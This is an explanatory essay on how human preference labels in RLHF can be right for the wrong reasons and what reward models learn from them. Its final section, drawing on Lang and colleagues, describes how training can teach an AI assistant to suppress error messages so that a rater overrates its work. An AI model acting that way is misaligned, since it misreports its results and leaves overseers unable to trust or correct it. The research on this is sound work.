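# Human feedback labels that are correct for the wrong reasons, and what reward models learn from them

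## Preference labels, reward models and the reasons behind a verdict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They collect many choices, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the AI model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The choices are usually recorded without explanations, so a person who picks the better response for a bad reason produces the same label as someone who picks it for a good one.

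In an invented example, someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Response A takes two paragraphs to give the answer as about 70 °C and explain the effect of low air pressure. Response B is a single line giving 100 °C. The rater does not know the answer or look it up. She picks A because it is longer and seems more thorough, and A happens to be right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions this habit among the known weaknesses of preference data, since a longer response can look more helpful.

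### What the record keeps

The choice adds one entry to the dataset. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) write such an entry as (x, y_a, y_b, l), where x is the prompt, y_a and y_b are the two responses, and l is the label for the winner. A physicist who chose A because of the temperature it gives would have left an identical entry. The choice is the verdict, and any reasons the rater gives in words are the rationale. The operative reason is whatever actually caused the choice, which for this rater was length.

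Public datasets are similarly sparse. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 items in which people wrote their own prompt, read replies from two models and marked a preference. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a rejection of both replies as 0.

Some collection interfaces also ask for details such as free-text notes or a strength of preference on a five-point or eight-point scale. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually drop the strength before training and reduce these ratings to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. Meta did use the strength of preference to train Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team stopped using it after seeing diminishing gains. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong. Raters weigh correctness, clarity, politeness and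 safety together, and as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes, the label does not show which quality decided the choice.

The Everest rater's habit of preferring the longer response produced a correct label because that response was also the accurate one. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, describes a similar problem in arithmetic. Some pupils solve (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and attaching a minus sign, which gives the correct answer, −3. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), where the answer is +3. In that study, 71% of such cases came from two question types in which a common mistake happens to give the right answer.

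A rater who judges by length is much like the pupils who use the faulty rule. Length is a surface cue, a feature that correlates with better responses in the data but does not make them better. Relying on it gives the wrong label on a conflict pair, where the response with more of the cue is the worse one. An example is a long, confident but wrong explanation of boiling points paired with a single correct line.

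### From comparisons to a trained policy

The pipeline Lambert describes starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Raters compare pairs of responses, preferably ones written by that model or a close relative, because phrasing differs between model families. Developers then fit the reward model. In the standard design, this is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number.

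In the last stage, the model under training, which researchers call the policy, generates responses to fresh samples of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the word choices of a frozen copy of the starting model. This loop can run for thousands of batches or more without a rater reading any of the responses. If the reward model has learned to score longer responses higher, nothing in the loop itself corrects that.

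In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train on that. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In both methods, the information about what people prefer still comes from the verdicts.

To get from verdicts to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

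$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the two-paragraph Everest answer (A) scores 2.0 and the one-liner (B) scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, for which the formula gives 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 82 times in 100. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. That loss is 0.20 if she picked A and 1.70 if she picked B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss.

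The formula has no term for length or accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of the responses the annotator was using on the sampled data. Each training update depends on the verdict and the two scores, so for this pair, a rater who judged by length and a rater who knew the physics push the model in the same direction.

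### Models that give reasons

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, writes a rationale that people can read, and then gives a verdict. Developers use the verdict as the source of reward.

A generative model can give poor reasons for a correct verdict. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and practical, while response B lectures on the amygdala. The model correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that A has a bulleted list. The reference rationale, which gives better reasons and serves as the standard for comparison, cites A's empathy.

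Developers can train such models with three kinds of supervision. Outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer or, for a judge, a correct verdict. Process supervision grades the steps of a solution, typically by marking each step of a mathematical derivation as correct, neutral or wrong. Rationale supervision trains a judge on both its verdict and the quality of its reasons. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the last two by whose reasoning is reviewed, the solver's or the judge's. These terms are not yet standard, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "process" for the judge's critique.

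Under pure outcome supervision, a judge who praises the bulleted list earns the same reward as one who praises the empathy, for the same verdict. Sun and colleagues state formally that two judges equally likely to reach the correct verdict can receive equal outcome reward while giving quite different rationales.

### Right and wrong verdicts, sound and unsound reasons

Verdict and reason can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. For the Everest pair they look like this:

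| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Picks A because water boils at a lower temperature in thin air | Picks A because it is longer |
| **Wrong verdict** | Works out that A is right, then clicks B by mistake | Picks B because it sounds more certain |

Sound reasoning can still end in a wrong verdict. *TRACE* (2026), which grades the structure of a language model's reasoning, lists several such slips, including an arithmetic error in the final step and choosing the wrong answer after reasoning correctly.

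An accuracy check compares each verdict with a reference label and counts the matches, so it doesn't distinguish right verdicts with sound rationales from right verdicts with flawed ones. Lai and colleagues add two measures that do. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, gets 75 verdicts right, and gives a flawed rationale for 30 of those 75. Its label accuracy is 75%, the same as that of a judge with 75 right verdicts and only five flawed rationales. Its spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale is flawed, is 30 out of 75, or 40%. Its fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and a sound rationale, is 45%.

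*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, on a real case. A user had asked for advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 on the count. Both models chose response B, as the human expert had. o3 pointed out that response A never names the product and breaks the limit, while o3-mini cited B's emoji and clearly labelled options. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini gave none, but both get full marks when only the verdict is scored.

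All of this requires a rationale to inspect. Scalar reward models and raters who only click don't provide one, so we can't tell whether their correct verdicts were reached for the right reasons.

### Mistaken, different and after-the-fact reasons

A mismatch between a rationale and a reference can mean that the reason is bad, that it is good but differs from the one in the reference, or that it had nothing to do with the choice. Each case needs a different remedy, and a mismatch score does not show which case applies.

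A mistaken reason can be true but irrelevant, like "It is longer" for response A, or it can be false. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on natural language feedback, show a judge comparing two accounts of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and picks the better one for its structure, though the human critique found historical errors in the other.

Researchers have written working tests to separate reasons that matter from reasons that don't. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a difference between responses as material if it substantively affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement of the prompt. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a stricter test, requiring the rationale to name a specific,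 substantive strength or fault. "Answer A is more accurate" fails, even when it is true. Such a test therefore rejects some rationales that are vague rather than wrong.

Two raters can also reach the same verdict for different but sound reasons. One might pick the Everest answer for the temperature it gives, and another for its explanation of air pressure. The best evidence comes from a related task, natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found 16 items out of 122 where annotators gave the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators have distinct reasoning profiles that may not be visible in label counts.

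A person can give the same label twice for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge a statement against a text and then against an image. Among 850 paired explanations, 234 kept both the label and a similar rationale, while 157 kept the label but changed the rationale. The researchers selected items on which the pattern of disagreement shifted between text and image, so the rate of 157 in 850 can't be generalized to ordinary rating work. The results do show that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the annotator's reason stayed the same.

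Grading rationales by comparing them with a reference can be misleading. Sun and colleagues note that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while resting on unsupported claims.

Raters can also give reasons that did not cause their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI responses. On four trials each, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to justify picking it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a response about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. Shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Those reasons cannot have produced the original choice, because they concern the response the participant had rejected. Because Wu swapped the responses, though, the experiment does not measure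 how often raters invent reasons for choices they really made.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study the same gap in AI judges. They call an explanation rationalised when it persuades readers but cites features that did not cause the decision. Since nobody can observe every influence on a judge, they keep two summaries fixed and change only the labels naming their source. If the explanation then changes, the label has influenced it. They measure this change even when the verdict stays the same, and they find substantial effects.

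A rater can give a sound rationale that isn't the reason she chose a response. If asked to explain her choice, the Everest rater might reread response A and write that it accounts for air pressure. Her rationale would pass every check described above, but she would still pick the longer answer next time because she was choosing by length.

### When taste decides

Everything so far has assumed that one response really is better. That assumption fails for Lambert's example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president, the choice between the poems has no right answer, though a verdict can match the rater's own settled taste or the majority's. "Right for the wrong reason" must then mean something narrower. A rater can still misdescribe a poem, such as by praising a rhyme that is not there, or choose it only because it appeared on the left.

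Researchers often handle differences in taste by keeping only the pairs on which people agree. For the creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and Wang and colleagues kept the 207 on which all three agreed. A "correct" verdict on such a test is therefore one that matches the annotators' consensus.

Judging many real pairs involves both taste and fact, and raters do not always give facts as much weight as they say they would. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people requested truthfulness more than any other value but sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

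## How raters reach a correct verdict for a mistaken reason

The Everest rater picked the accurate response because it was longer, but she could have reached the same label in other ways. She could have misread one of the responses, made two mistakes that cancelled out, or guessed. She could also have chosen on a quick impression and come up with reasons afterwards, in which case even she may not know why she chose it. Researchers have studied some of these possibilities closely and others hardly at all.

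### Trusting a confident tone

Checking facts takes effort, and raters often have easier cues to use, such as how confident a response sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects judgements of accuracy. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

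| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed many errors, and they found the fewest in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

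In this experiment, trusting a confident tone would often have led a rater to the less accurate response. The same habit produces a correct label when the confident response is also the accurate one. By contrast, a rater who took technical language as a sign of knowledge would have been right more often than wrong, because the researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of responses written in technical language and 25.0% of those written in simple words. But with only about 60 checked responses in each group, that gap is about four responses.

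Accuracy also had limited influence on raters' overall scores. In a separate experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues compared one group's quality scores with the errors that another group had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters in both experiments scored each response separately, so the results show how a cue can sway raters but not how many preference labels are correct because of it.

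### Misreadings, cancelling errors and guesses

Suppose the Everest rater misreads response B's 100 °C as 10 °C and rejects the response as absurd. She is right to reject B, but B doesn't contain the mistake she objects to.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels in a natural language inference (NLI) task with three options: true, false or possibly either. Among 1,415 explanations, the researchers found six, spread over three items, that showed the annotator had misread a sentence. In all six cases, the label differed from the other annotators' labels for that item, so none of these misreadings led to a correct label by luck. A misreading is more likely to lead to the correct choice in a preference pair because there are two options instead of three.

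Two errors can also cancel out. A rater who believes that water boils at 100 °C everywhere will probably prefer response B, but if she clicks A by accident, her label is correct. This should be rare, since both errors must occur on the same pair. If a rater misjudges 30% of pairs and independently misclicks on 2%, a misclick will turn a wrong judgement into a correct label about six times in 1,000 pairs, and a right judgement into an incorrect label about 14 times.

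Guessing probably matters more. If a rater can tell which response is better in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses at random on the other 40, she will get about 80 right. About 20 of those will be lucky guesses, so roughly a quarter of her correct labels will have no reason behind them.

How often real raters guess is hard to establish. The 50 people in Wu's experiment compared pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between AI responses, and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they would have known it for about 12% of the pairs. But this estimate treats the existing labels as correct, and Wu notes that the dataset's own researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. Differences in taste and mistakes in the original labels could explain much of the disagreement.

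### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

A rater may also choose on impulse and then sincerely give a reason that played no part in the choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They reported that people are sometimes unaware of even a strong influence on them. In their best-known demonstration, as Wu summarises it, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences they thought they saw in the stockings.

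Researchers still dispute how to interpret this work. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that their data could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how to respond. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal.

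The stockings result is also limited because the effect of position appears only in the totals. Some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and nobody can say which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

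Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including suspicions they voiced after the experiment, the total was no more than 26%. Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, which could not have been reasons for their original choice. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

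The researchers called this effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues thought no research programme had taken up Nisbett and Wilson's work, and a year later, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they presented choice blindness as a way to continue it.

First impressions can also affect the reasons raters give for a verdict. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response written for a different prompt. They told raters to judge facts in absolute terms, and a response's factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt, but raters still marked these responses as less factual. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decided the response was bad and then became more likely to see errors in it. The faults raters list may therefore be a result of their verdict instead of the reason for it.

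### Swapping AI responses

Wu applied the choice blindness method to preference annotation. Participants recruited through the online platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and justified ten of their choices in writing, including the four that Wu swapped. The justification page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". It did not show the other response or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

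Of the 50 participants, 39 did not object to any of their four swaps. Wu also traced what each of the 200 justifications for a swapped response was about:

| What the justification matched | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praises further detail about Columbus, found only in the chosen response |
| The response shown in its place | 42 (21%) | Praises a list of steps, found only in the swapped response |
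| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
| None, because the participant noticed the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

The 42 justifications that matched the swapped response, like the one about Lucifer, cannot explain the original choices. The 69 that matched the chosen response are more reassuring, because those participants evidently remembered something about what they had picked. But remembering a feature doesn't prove that they chose the response because of it. The 71 vague justifications would suit almost any response, so the swap cannot show that they are false. Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu acknowledges that a check by human coders would strengthen it.

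The reasons people state are therefore an unreliable guide to the reasons behind their choices, even when they sound specific. The justifications for undetected swaps looked just like those for real choices in length and in the time people took to write them. A developer reading them would have no easy way to tell which to trust.

Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, changing only what they saw while explaining their choice, so these results do not show that they chose badly. A participant could have picked the better response for a good reason and then written a muddled defence of the other one. The swaps also did not reverse any training labels. Wu trained reward models on reversed labels in a separate experiment, and made those labels by altering an existing dataset.

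The study's design may also have made the swaps easier to miss than they would be in professional annotation, where tools often keep both responses on screen. Wu's participants had to rely on memory, and they were reading short texts on subjects they may not have cared about.

### Whether people really miss the swaps

A participant who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen in response to surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils also widened more on swapped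 trials than on ordinary ones, including when they had said nothing.

Some participants said they kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had assumed the mismatches were part of the experiment.

The evidence was weaker for faces, which are harder to remember. In a second experiment, 23 people viewed black-and-white portraits and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. This measure is also imperfect, because people who have just learned about the trick may work out which pairs it affected. Still, the results undermine the claim that people who don't object to a swap haven't noticed it. Nine of Wu's participants also described the swap in a later questionnaire, even though they had never objected to one.

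Wu replies that the distinction makes no practical difference, because annotation platforms don't measure raters' pupils. That seems right for written reasons. Eight of the ten silent participants in Grassi's first experiment said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped image. A reason that someone knowingly makes up to get through a task is no better a record of her choice than one she sincerely believes. But if many people notice the swaps, the experiments are much weaker evidence that raters don't know their own preferences.

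### The same label for different or rejected reasons

In studies without any deception, annotators also sometimes agree on a label but explain it differently, which Jiang and colleagues call within-label variation. In one item, a speaker complains about being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and annotators judge the statement "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator marked it false because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another marked it false because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. These annotators had different views of what the two sentences were about.

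Annotators who all choose the same label can still reason differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* sorted explanations from two NLI datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noticing missing information or drawing on knowledge of the world. When all four annotators chose the same label, any two of their explanations used the same kind of reasoning 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Annotators who used the same kind of reasoning were likely to agree on the label, but the reverse held less reliably.

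Reasons can differ without being bad, so these figures can't serve as error rates. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, came closer to measuring bad reasons by asking annotators to judge explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, with the writers' names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

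The annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations (89%). In the other 221 cases, they either rejected what they had written or said they did not know. In one of these cases, a passage said that some people had made little effort to convert the locals or expand their territory, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. All four annotators said that this contradicted the statement that the Jesuits had helped with both. One explained, "They did not try to expand their territory." The other three later accepted that explanation, but the annotator who wrote it was no longer sure. The label stood because the other annotators still upheld their own explanations for it.

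Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if no annotator upholds their own explanation for it. By that standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Each had at least one failed explanation, so together they account for at least 129 of the 221 failed explanations. That leaves at most 92 cases, or about 5% of all label-explanation pairs, in which an annotator did not uphold their explanation for a label that was not counted as an error.

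This ceiling is the closest thing to a count of right labels with bad reasons, but it misses faulty reasons that the annotators who wrote them still believed. Most of the other three annotators accepted the explanation in only 83% of the pairs. The 5% also includes cases where annotators changed their minds after reading other explanations or were merely unsure. Three of the annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was one of the researchers, so they probably took more care than hurried crowdworkers would.

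A rater may stand by an explanation that was not the actual reason for the label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the VariErr explanations as capturing reasoning at the time of labelling, not rationalisation afterwards. Writing the reason along with the label does shorten the delay, but Johansson's participants explained their choices immediately, and many still gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

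VariErr concerns inference, where annotators can check a label against two short sentences. None of the preference studies discussed here counted how often raters picked the better response for an invalid reason. Wu measured whether people noticed a swap, and Hosking and colleagues measured how tone affects the errors people see. The 5% ceiling may not hold for preference labels, because AI responses are longer, facts are harder to check, and a guess between two options is right half the time.

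### Preferences made up on the spot

The raters described so far had a preference, even if they explained it badly. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often lack one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might decide differently on another day. According to the paper, developers should find out whether ratings reflect real preferences before working out how to combine them.

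The main test is whether a person rates similar material consistently. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses from 1 to 100, the researchers looked for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. In about 20% of the matched pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

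The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, the same person scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54. Such an answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on the rater's mood. The researchers had selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the figures don't mean that 57% of all recorded preferences are non-attitudes.

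A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In 17% of 281 comparisons between prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the two scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and zero to a reworded version of it. But the comparisons come from only three pairs of prompts, and the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the comparisons.

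Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these raters were not just careless, because PluriHarms had already excluded anyone who failed its attention checks, and the remaining raters handled clear-cut prompts sensibly. A better objection is that models trained on such data work well in practice, so the data must contain plenty of real signal. The researchers suggest that the flaws may be harmless in typical use, that models may learn robust patterns despite them, or that the human ratings used to evaluate models may share the same flaws, which would hide the problem. They also accept that nobody yet knows how common invalid preferences are or how much harm they do. Their data show that unstable ratings exist in real datasets, but not that most ratings are unstable.

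A preference formed on the spot can also be sound. A physicist seeing the two Everest responses for the first time would form her preference by comparing the temperatures, and would form the same one next week. Consistency does not guarantee a good reason either, since a rater who always picks the longer response would pass any test that repeats the same pairs.

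## What a verdict does and does not tell a reward model

The dataset stores only verdicts, so whether a rater's reason ever affects a reward model depends on how training uses each entry.

### The loss and its gradient

Write $\Delta$ for the winning response's score minus the losing response's score, $r_w - r_l$, and $P$ for the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded verdict. The loss from the Everest example is then

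$$L = -\log P = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-P)$, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-P)\,(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l)$$

Each training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The factor $1-P$ makes the step larger when the model gave the verdict a low probability. In the Everest example, the model gave response A a probability of 0.82, so a verdict for A scales the step by 0.18. A verdict for B would reverse the step's direction and scale it by 0.82.

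The gradient depends only on the prompt, the two responses, the verdict and the current parameters. The rater's reason is not among them, so the same verdict produces the same update whether she thought about air pressure, counted the lines or tossed a coin. Wang and colleagues criticise Bradley–Terry training on these grounds in their paper on natural language feedback.

Training also discards a rater's good reasons. Suppose a reward model scores responses using one weight for accuracy and one for length. Response A is both more accurate and longer, so a verdict for A raises both weights. If A leads by the same amount on both features, the weights rise equally, even if the rater was a physicist who chose A for its accuracy and never noticed its length.

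A mistaken reason can therefore affect the reward model only indirectly. It may lead the rater to a different verdict on another pair, or change which pairs developers collect and keep. It may also show up in information beyond the verdict, such as a written explanation or a strength rating. The physicist might call A "much better" where the rater who judges by length calls it "slightly better", and some training methods would treat the two entries differently. But the strength rating only hints at the reason, since a rater who strongly prefers long answers could also say "much better".

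### One hundred pairs and two raters

A rater's reason for a verdict can matter because it also affects the rater's verdicts on other pairs. In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, the accurate response is longer in 80 pairs and shorter in the other 20, the conflict pairs. One rater judges by accuracy and the other by length, so they agree on all 80 pairs where the accurate response is longer and disagree on all 20 conflict pairs.

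The reward model has a weight $a$ for accuracy and a weight $b$ for length, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit on each feature. In the 80 pairs, the winner leads on both features, so the score difference is $a+b$. In a conflict pair, the accurate response is shorter, so the score difference in its favour is $a-b$. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, a common form of regularisation that stops the weights from growing without limit.

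With the 80 pairs alone, the quantity to minimise is

$$80\log(1+e^{-(a+b)}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves this expression unchanged, and it has only one minimum, so the two weights must be equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 80/(1+e^{2a})$, so both weights are about 1.87. The score difference on a conflict pair is then exactly zero.

The 20 conflict pairs break the tie. The accuracy-judging rater's verdicts on them add $20\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$ to the total, and the length-judging rater's verdicts add $20\log(1+e^{-(b-a)})$.

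| Training data | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Probability that the accurate response wins a conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 pairs alone | 1.87 | 1.87 | 50% |
| All 100, judged by accuracy | 3.19 | 0.54 | 93% |
| All 100, judged by length | 0.54 | 3.19 | 7% |

All three models give the accurate response a 98% probability of winning on pairs like the 80, so all three would score perfectly on a test made up of such pairs. The two raters' different reasons affect the model only through their verdicts on the other 20.

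The exact tie also depends on how the model measures the features. If the longer response were two units longer instead of one, training on the 80 pairs alone would produce a model that picks the longer, inaccurate response on conflict pairs. A neural network has no such explicit scale, but it learns some features more easily than others. When two features explain the data equally well, the network probably relies on the one it learns more easily.

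### Keeping only the correct labels

Suppose an expert audits the length-judging rater's 100 labels and the developers delete every wrong one. Those are exactly the 20 conflict pairs, the only pairs that could separate accuracy from length. All the remaining labels are correct, but the model again weights accuracy and length equally and does no better than chance on conflict pairs.

The audit still raises the accurate response's chance of winning a conflict pair from 7% to 50%. Correcting the 20 labels instead of deleting them would raise it to 93%, the same as training on the accuracy-judging rater's labels. Correcting five and deleting the other 15 would raise it to 84%.

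Filtering for agreement has the same effect. If both raters label all 100 pairs and the developers keep only those the raters agree on, the 20 conflict pairs disappear. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding inconsistent annotators and giving less weight to items where annotators vary. That could remove many careless answers, but the length-judging rater is perfectly consistent, so she would not be excluded, and the conflict pairs would lose weight because the two raters disagree on them.

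An AI auditor biased toward long responses would mark the accuracy-judging rater's verdicts on conflict pairs as mistakes. The developers would then delete 20 labels that were correct and made for a good reason.

Even so, deletion has worked better than correction in some practical tests. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four datasets. In the main experiment, the method with the highest average score on every dataset was to check each label against six public reward models and remove the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. Flipping those labels instead gave lower scores on all four datasets, and on three of them the scores were lower than with no cleaning.

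The likely explanation is that the voting models were sometimes wrong, and flipping a correct label does more damage than deleting it. Yeh and Li measured success by another reward model's average score and by GPT-4o's comparisons of responses. Neither measure isolates conflict pairs, so a policy could improve on both and still follow a surface cue when that cue is misleading.

With a more reliable check, developers can flip labels more safely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When a single baseline reward model made the decisions, people agreed with only 69% and 57%, respectively.

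### Raters who see only part of what happened

Correcting labels requires someone who can tell which response is better, but on long tasks a rater may see only part of what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a rater who fills in the missing part from her own beliefs.

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA, and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation fails and the assistant has discarded the error, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it. A rater who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The rater's rule of preferring logs without errors would give correct verdicts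 if the assistant never hid errors.

To describe this mathematically, Lang and colleagues give the rater a belief $B(s \mid o)$, the probability she assigns to a history of events $s$ after seeing the observation $o$. If $G(s)$ is the true value of that history to her, she compares observations by their expected value:

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected values in place of the true ones. Standard training treats her verdicts as judgements of what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each history always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons recover only how good each history looks to her, up to a constant. The policy with the highest learned reward is therefore the one that looks best to her.

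They show that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks as good, then the best-looking policy must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes the rater overestimate its performance by more than the optimal policy would. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to stop her underestimating its performance.

Developers might hope to solve the problem by finding out what the rater believes and allowing for it. Lang and colleagues prove that this is not always enough, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of her beliefs. Her verdicts are compatible with every value function $\tilde{G}$ of the form

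$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ is harmless because adding the same amount to every history doesn't change which one is best, but adding $G'$ can. The kernel $\ker B$ contains every change in value that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes. The image $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the value functions that developers can build by summing rewards for the individual states in a history. The intersection of the two is a linear subspace that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Adding any element of it to the true values leaves all the rater's choice probabilities unchanged.

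Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. If she values an installation with error messages left on at 6 and one with them switched off at 2, she values the log at 4. If those values were 0 and 8 instead, she would still value the log at 4 and give the same verdicts. But an assistant trained on the second set of values would learn to switch off error messages.

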